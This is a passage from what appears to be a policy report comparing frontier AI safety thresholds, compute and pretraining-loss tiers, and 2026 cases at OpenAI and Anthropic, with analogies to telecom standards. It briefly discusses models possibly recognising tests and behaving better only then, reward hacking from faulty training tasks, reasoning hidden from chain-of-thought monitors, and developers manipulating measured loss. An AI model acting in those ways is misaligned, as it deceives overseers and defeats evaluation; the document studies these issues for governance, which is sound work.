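A complete break therefore looks unlikely, but smaller divisions are possible. In *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, Tomás (2026) reports an analyst firm's warning about disagreements over spectrum and network architecture. Different frequencies would be a nuisance, though phones already support dozens of bands. The choice of architecture could do more to separate suppliers. Neenan reports that an AT&T executive at the July event favoured standardised hardware with most functions in software, and added that this would probably hurt Chinese companies, which sell all-in-one equipment. Such a design could go through 3GPP as an ordinary technical proposal and still have the effect Washington wants. Meanwhile, China has a pilot programme that aims to produce its own set of 6G technical solutions by 2029.

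Haste may threaten the shared standard more than a deliberate split does. Sun (孙, 2026), in *盯上6G？*, quotes a Qualcomm executive who said that the US government had asked for commercial 6G in 2029 and at least three devices before the Los Angeles Olympics in July 2028. 3GPP does not plan to freeze the protocols until December 2028. Any device ready for the Games would have to follow an unfinished specification or a private one, as Verizon's early 5G equipment did. Its makers would then want the final standard to match what they had already built.

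## Capability thresholds written by AI companies

At least twelve AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published their own safety frameworks, whereas telecom companies negotiate a single specification in 3GPP. Most of the safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are the closest thing to capability tiers now in use. The company that sets a threshold also decides whether its own model has reached it.

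### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Zhipu AI of China and Samsung, which also helps write mobile standards. Their central promise was to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds, which each company chose for itself.

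The Seoul summit spread an existing practice. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. Most other companies published theirs later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks, including those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which the summit had asked for. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, eight for halting development, and nine specify how often to evaluate models. All twelve have some accountability mechanism.

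None of the twelve companies is Chinese. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published the best-known Chinese framework in July 2025. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each risk. A model below the yellow line needs only routine monitoring, one that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one that crosses the red line should have its development or deployment suspended. The risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrolled AI research, and they overlap heavily with those in the American frameworks. But the publishers offer the framework as guidance for developers in general, which is weaker than a company's promise about its own models.

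### The three leading frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The table paraphrases the main thresholds, using the September 2025 wording for Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
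|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | None | *High:* automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. *Critical:* does this against many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biological and chemical | *Known weapons:* significantly helps people with basic technical training. *Novel weapons:* replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need | *High:* gives novices meaningful help with known threats. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job itself | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
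| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or automation doubles the rate of AI progress | Achieves a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has substantially accelerated AI progress above historical rates |

OpenAI requires tighter security for a model that reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to the Critical level when it published the framework. Google DeepMind links its AI-research threshold to a numbered level of security. The April revision of its framework added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and a stronger security standard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*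 welcomes these changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known biological weapons, it plans to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, vetting for users exempt from the filters, and security against theft of the model. For AI research, it plans to log and analyse all critical development work and to publish risk reports with outside review. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

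That is a retreat from earlier versions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model past the AI-research threshold if it needs time to make a strong safety case and has either clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case. The promise does not cover a close race against a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. This gap reflects the prisoner's dilemma that Cihon described.

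### Two thresholds under pressure

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's first steps, including isolating test environments, monitoring the model's actions and pausing internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

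So a voluntary threshold can impose real burdens on a company. But OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had to design much of its response after the evaluation, and then announced that it would revise the framework.

Anthropic's case was less clear. On 10 November it disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its AI-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

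Outsiders could check only part of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR had unusually good access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Outsiders cannot repeat this assessment from the published evidence, whereas a second laboratory can repeat a phone's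 power test.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any specific incident or concern, so it is unclear how much the threshold influenced the decision.

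Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. In July it clarified that AI's contribution would not count as crossing the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed. The company published good reasons for this. But Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the company's own oversight trust, while a phone maker that wants to change a conformance test has to persuade its competitors in 3GPP.

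### Levels that do not line up

The thresholds in the table differ in what they measure as well as in how high they are set. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the additional harm it would cause. A model could automate attacks well enough to reach OpenAI's High level without causing enough additional harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold, perhaps because few attackers could get access to it.

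The companies also compare their models with different baselines. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses what attackers could do without generative AI. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests using the best AI models of 2023. The same model appears to contribute less when it is compared with a later baseline.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy described the danger but left the exact level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, in tests on a simulated company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and applied the matching safeguards. Anthropic's policy required no safeguards in response to Mythos Preview's stronger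 result, although the company could still take precautions.

Biology looks more promising, because all three companies set a lower threshold at roughly the same point, where a model could help people with modest skills or resources cause mass harm. Anterola and colleagues warn that the companies agree only in wording. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. It also acknowledged that its upper threshold, read literally, already covered many models, and it rewrote that threshold in May.

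### Cyber risk in dollars

To compare such thresholds, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm. For each type of attack:

*expected harm per year = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success*

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds. They then multiply this difference by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access.

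Their cyber example starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime would cost the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the total among ten types of attack. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Without AI, there are 50,000 attacks a year. Half succeed, at $4 million each, which comes to $100 billion.
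2. A model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attacks, or 5,000.
3. Of these, 60% succeed, matching the model's six completions in ten attempts. That is 3,000 successes.
4. At $4 million each, the added harm is $12 billion.

Phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, adds an estimated $19.2 billion in losses, assuming 16 million extra attempts, a 12% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt. All ten types together add $67.9 billion.

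The example includes only the extra attacks. If the existing ransomware attackers also used the model and reached the same 60% success rate, the harm in that category would rise from $100 billion to $132 billion, so AI would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The release multiplier varies by type of attacker, because a state agency can pass a customer check more easily than a petty criminal can.

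| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper's benchmark is $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. A developer's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to bring the $67.9 billion estimate below that benchmark. The comparison is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while the estimate is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes.

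Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the ten categories' values to add up to $500 billion and that the release multipliers are their own guesses. They also leave out any benefit from AI in defence, which is probably greatest against phishing and other common crimes. Removing all the added harm from those crimes would still leave about $18 billion. Their conclusion about public access also holds at the low end of the $500 billion estimate's range, where the added harm is $13.6 billion.

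That result is less useful for setting a tier than it appears. By the paper's figures, a model that never completed the network attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, far over the $1 billion benchmark, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes. The method is better for showing how much the form of release matters than for finding the capability at which a new tier should begin.

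### A cyber floor that can be tested

The proposed threshold therefore does not rest on the dollar figures. It is a *floor*, a minimum that every company would share and could make stricter. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole 32-step attack at all, using a fixed set of tools and up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. No model before 2026 had done this. The fixed allowance matters because success keeps rising as a model gets more tokens.

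To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success raises the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still be enough. The result would then depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Fixing the number in advance, as they propose, would at least treat developers equally. 3GPP's receiver test, with its adjustable length, is more careful.

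The floor also can no longer separate the most capable models from one another, because two models had already passed it by April 2026. Anterola and colleagues propose higher steps for finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and for breaking into well-defended systems without human help. One group's AI agents had already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, so models may soon pass the first of these steps too.

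### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, the paper considers a minimum capability threshold but concludes that it cannot defend one. It divides an attack into six stages, from the initial idea to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. AI models have so far helped most with the stages that depend on information, while other stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. A model that raised the chance of success at the first stage from 50% to 100% would double the overall chance, but that chance would still be very small.

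Researchers can estimate cyber risks from millions of real incidents. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record against which to check experts' estimates of how many attacks will occur, how likely they are to succeed or how much harm they would do.

There is also no biological equivalent of the 32-step network attack. A suitable test would cover every stage, be too hard for current models to get a perfect score, and have been validated by more than one company. Anthropic's trials with human experts come closest. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5, the ratio rose to 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Opus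 4.6 may also have recognised that it was being tested.

The paper describes a possible floor for use once experts have produced estimates for each stage. It would apply if AI multiplied the overall chance of success by an agreed figure, such as two, mainly by helping with the practical stages. According to the paper, the barriers at those stages are real but weakening as AI tools for biological design and automated laboratories improve.

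### Measuring the speed of AI research

Automated AI research has no single victim or method of attack, so Anterola and colleagues measure how fast AI is improving instead. Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress to double, which over a year yields one extra year's worth of progress. OpenAI's requires progress at five times the normal rate for "several months". If that means three months, it yields 15 months' worth of progress in three, again one extra year's worth. Anterola and colleagues adopt the five-fold rate over at least three months as the common floor. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to be consistent with that floor.

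They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's own version of the index gave Mythos Preview 161 points in April 2026. Opus 4.5 had scored 145 points 134 days earlier:

- recent rate: 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year
- earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year
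- ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.7

This is well short of five, so Mythos Preview did not cross the floor. Anthropic would still not cross it by keeping up 2.7 times its earlier rate for a year, even though it would gain 1.7 extra years of progress, considerably more than it would gain by doubling its rate. The two thresholds are equivalent only for an acceleration that lasts about three months. A slower, sustained acceleration would not cross a floor set this way, which may be why Anthropic could judge its own threshold met in November at a pace that might not meet the common one.

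The paper calls its floor conservative because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help. It also notes that benchmark scores cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration, and that a company could delay a release to stay under the limit.

### A draft that several developers could adopt?

The cyber floor is the most complete when compared with the ITU's requirements for 5G. It has a stated level and a repeatable test, which the UK's AI Security Institute has already run on models from more than one company. The AI-research floor has a formula, but it still needs an agreed index and developers who report release dates honestly. The biological floor is a research plan. If the statistical rule were better, several developers could probably adopt the cyber floor now without much difficulty, partly because their best models have already exceeded it.

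None of the three has a body to adopt it or a consequence for ignoring it. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a shared minimum. A company whose framework sets no cyber threshold therefore cannot be penalised for breaking one. They suggest that the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a successor to SB 53 could eventually make a shared minimum enforceable.

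Developers have some reason to want a shared test. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence that those competitors are being careful, and a shared test would supply part of that evidence. Anthropic suggests that standards organisations or auditors could carry out voluntary reviews of developers' safety arguments until governments take over. Ortutay reports that Amodei went further on 30 November, calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

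## Tiers set by training compute or by pretraining loss

The ITU's requirements for 5G are mostly numbers that engineers can check by a published method. Of the measures proposed for AI tiers, training compute and pretraining loss come closest to this. Legislators in Europe and the United States already use compute to decide which models and developers carry extra duties. Loss has no legal role yet, but OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to share limits based on it.

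### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate the compute of a training run with a short formula:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of text, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation.

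Developers rarely publish these figures, but outsiders guess at them. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models may have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each one:

1. Tokens: 450 billion × 60 = 27 trillion.
2. Operations: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 7.3 × 10^25.

Someone who knew only the hardware could also check the result. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 25,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would need 84 days to do the same work. The formula covers only pretraining, so the developer has to add the operations used in later stages such as reinforcement learning.

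### Thresholds in law

A model of that size would be above the European Union's threshold and below those of California and New York.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | *All developers above the threshold:* publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical incidents within 15 days. *Those that also meet the revenue test:* publish and follow a safety framework |
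| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety test results |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. President Biden signed the federal order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

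None of these laws blocks a model merely for crossing the threshold. In the European Union, crossing it only creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The revenue tests spare small companies and universities the heavier duties, but they don't measure danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet could train a very capable model and still have only the lighter duties in California.

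### Why a fixed number drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach would soon fall below every threshold now in force:

| Time | Operations needed | EU threshold (10^25) | California and New York (10^26) |
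|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10^26 | Above | At the threshold |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The sixfold figure is an average, and the compute needed will fall more slowly for some abilities than for others. But even with a threefold yearly gain, the compute needed for the capability would fall below the European threshold in just over two years.

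A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips improve and get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 operations, and some of their models will be unremarkable by then. The same threshold can therefore exclude a dangerous small model and include a harmless large one. Legislators anticipated some of this, so the Commission can amend the European figure without a new act, and California's technology department has to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

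Caputo's more basic objection, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), was that most frontier AI laws assumed developers would make models more capable by enlarging pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". The results of 2026 contradict this, but the objection still stands because the other methods have worked too.

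### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the drift had already affected its own models. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, the company clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own can miss strong models, and that it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called the figure a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than of its competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

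A company that argues for heavier regulation of itself deserves some credit, but a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress if yearly gains are sixfold.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26. One model above that level is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's law, but the reports the law requires for each new frontier model would not cover Anthropic's smaller models.

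The disclosure matters more for international agreements, because many proposals rely on inspectors finding and monitoring every large cluster of chips. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing than people thought, a smaller, hidden cluster might be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on the level at which dangerous abilities begin. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, which is hard to hide.

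The link between the compute used to train a model and that model's ability has weakened, but Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

### What a loss figure means

Pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text, rather than how much compute was used to train it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 25%, the loss for this word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or 1.39. If it was 50%, the loss is 0.69. The tester does this for every token in a long text that the model has not seen, then takes the average,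 which would be zero for a perfect predictor.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase. The figures below for the two oldest models come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and those for the two newest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column shows each loss converted back into a typical probability.

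| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Small reductions in loss may bring large gains in ability. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

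Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute.

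Some of this could be measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right. OpenAI's change of tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o can't explain a bend in 2026, because it happened in 2024.

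In Anthropic's figures, which use different test data, the decline in loss also speeds up, but less sharply. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. From April to November 2026 it fell at about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast.

### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and on what they must achieve before any of them exceeds it. His example is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects this method, like other current ways of checking a model's behaviour, to become less reliable as loss falls.

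Pretraining loss is useful for setting tiers because it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do when models approach full marks. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

The proposal is still an outline. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that several people at OpenAI quickly said the company was not making a specific proposal. There may be little time to develop it. If loss kept falling at the recent rate from the 0.732 reached by OpenAI's unreleased model, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. By comparison, the ITU's procedure for 5G took more than four years.

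### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return. His main evidence against using loss as a limit comes from comparing it with a capability index.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* presents scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anterola and colleagues used to measure the pace of progress. The index uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's capability from its benchmark results, along with how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Two models can therefore have comparable scores even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The spacing depends on the statistical assumptions, so ten points at the top of the scale need not represent the same gain as ten at the bottom.

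Kaplan set scores on Anthropic's version of the index against the loss of each model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude losses are lower only because Anthropic measures on different text and in different units. Within each company's models, ability rose greatly with almost no change in loss, and most of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is the stronger model. Epoch AI's public scores support this ranking. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and o3 scores 146.8, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

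*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. Tiers meant to contain dangerous abilities need an upper bound, which loss therefore tends not to provide.

Kaplan's examples date from 2024 and 2025, when pretraining was improving slowly and reinforcement learning quickly. In 2026 loss also fell quickly, but according to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. So the relation between loss and capability wasn't stable in either period. Pachocki himself listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of measuring loss, and his phrase "other measurements" could include a capability score. Kaplan's argument is strong against a limit based on loss alone, but much weaker against one that combines loss with other measures.

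### Making a model look worse

Under a ceiling, a developer gains by making its model score badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test text.

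Anyone would notice that trick, but Kaplan describes subtler ones, such as changing how training winds down at the end, adding a second training objective or testing the model on text formatted differently from its training data. Each could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse. The developer would lose almost no revenue, since customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie than one of these changes.

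This comparison is a little too favourable to the index. A developer could submit a deliberately weakened version for testing and sell a better one, unless the tester checks that the two are the same. People also disagree about how easy loss is to manipulate. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's loss with only trivial harm to the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be simple but considers loss harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

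Changes made in good faith could cause as much trouble. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company might, for good technical reasons, start training models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps. Its loss would then no longer be comparable with any other company's.

### The push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Developers who couldn't improve the base model would apply more reinforcement learning to a smaller one. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit.

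A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks and links some recent incidents of misbehaviour to faulty ones. Kaplan argues that stronger base models learn good behaviour more readily. He cites misbehaviour scores for four models that went through the later stages of training together. The score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

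Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during tests.

Pachocki has the opposite worry, that a stronger base model can do more without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less for overseers to read. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found this, but expects the AI models that do the monitoring to improve too. Neither side has data to settle which danger is greater. Limiting both pretraining loss and ability after reinforcement learning would at least remove the incentive to switch from one training method to the other.

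### Progress that nobody uses

The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development and supports Pachocki's idea, though it calls the idea "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". Its main reservation is that researchers could still discover better methods under a limit on training, and these discoveries would pile up unused. Someone could steal them, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose. If methods improved sixfold a year, the unused improvements would be worth about 2.4 times the compute after a six-month halt and six times after a one-year halt.

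Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile. The later burst would outweigh it only by doing more harm than the extra time does good, and developers could soften the burst by raising the limit gradually. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into pretraining methods. They also think that today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, in which case a limit on pretraining loss would not be effective for long.

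Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting research directly by capping the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. This would limit the experiments behind new methods as well as the final training run. The difficulty is defining capability research, because a company could relabel it as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer to count too much as capability research rather than too little. If the boundary proves hard to judge, they suggest also counting narrow safety work, narrow product development or both. Counting everything a company does would be simpler still, but they prefer to leave companies free to spend their remaining computing power on safety.

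Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out related figures that the company has begun to publish, including the share of its research that AI performs and how it divides its computing power.

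### What a shared test and a judge would need

OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet compare their losses even if both report honestly. Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into more pieces, and each piece is easier to predict. Suppose that two models read the same 1,000 characters:

- The first divides them into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.80. The total is 200.
- The second divides them into 320 tokens, with an average loss of 0.625. The total is also 200.

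The models predict the text equally well, but the second appears 22% better and would reach a common limit sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.2 for both. This correction is easy, but companies would have to agree on it. As with the chip rate in the 3G dispute, the choice of number would help some companies and hurt others.

A common test text would also have to be much broader than one company's code, and large enough for small differences in loss to be meaningful. It would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't keep similar text out of their training data. They would be tempted to do so because training on such text would lower the loss and bring their models closer to the limit, whereas with most tests developers are tempted to train on the questions. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could produce a suitable text fairly easily.

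Checking a loss limit is harder than testing a phone, and Pachocki doesn't say who should do it. A laboratory can test a finished handset, but whoever checks a loss limit would need the base model from before reinforcement learning and proof that the finished model came from it. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data for signs of manipulation. Auditors might also train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability emerges. They would have to do this for unreleased models, because a check at release would come too late. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for the best one on sale.

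Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to their own staff's. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a precedent for handling the secrets involved. Anthropic could redact the published report, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. Even with its access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, whereas a single loss figure would be easier to judge.

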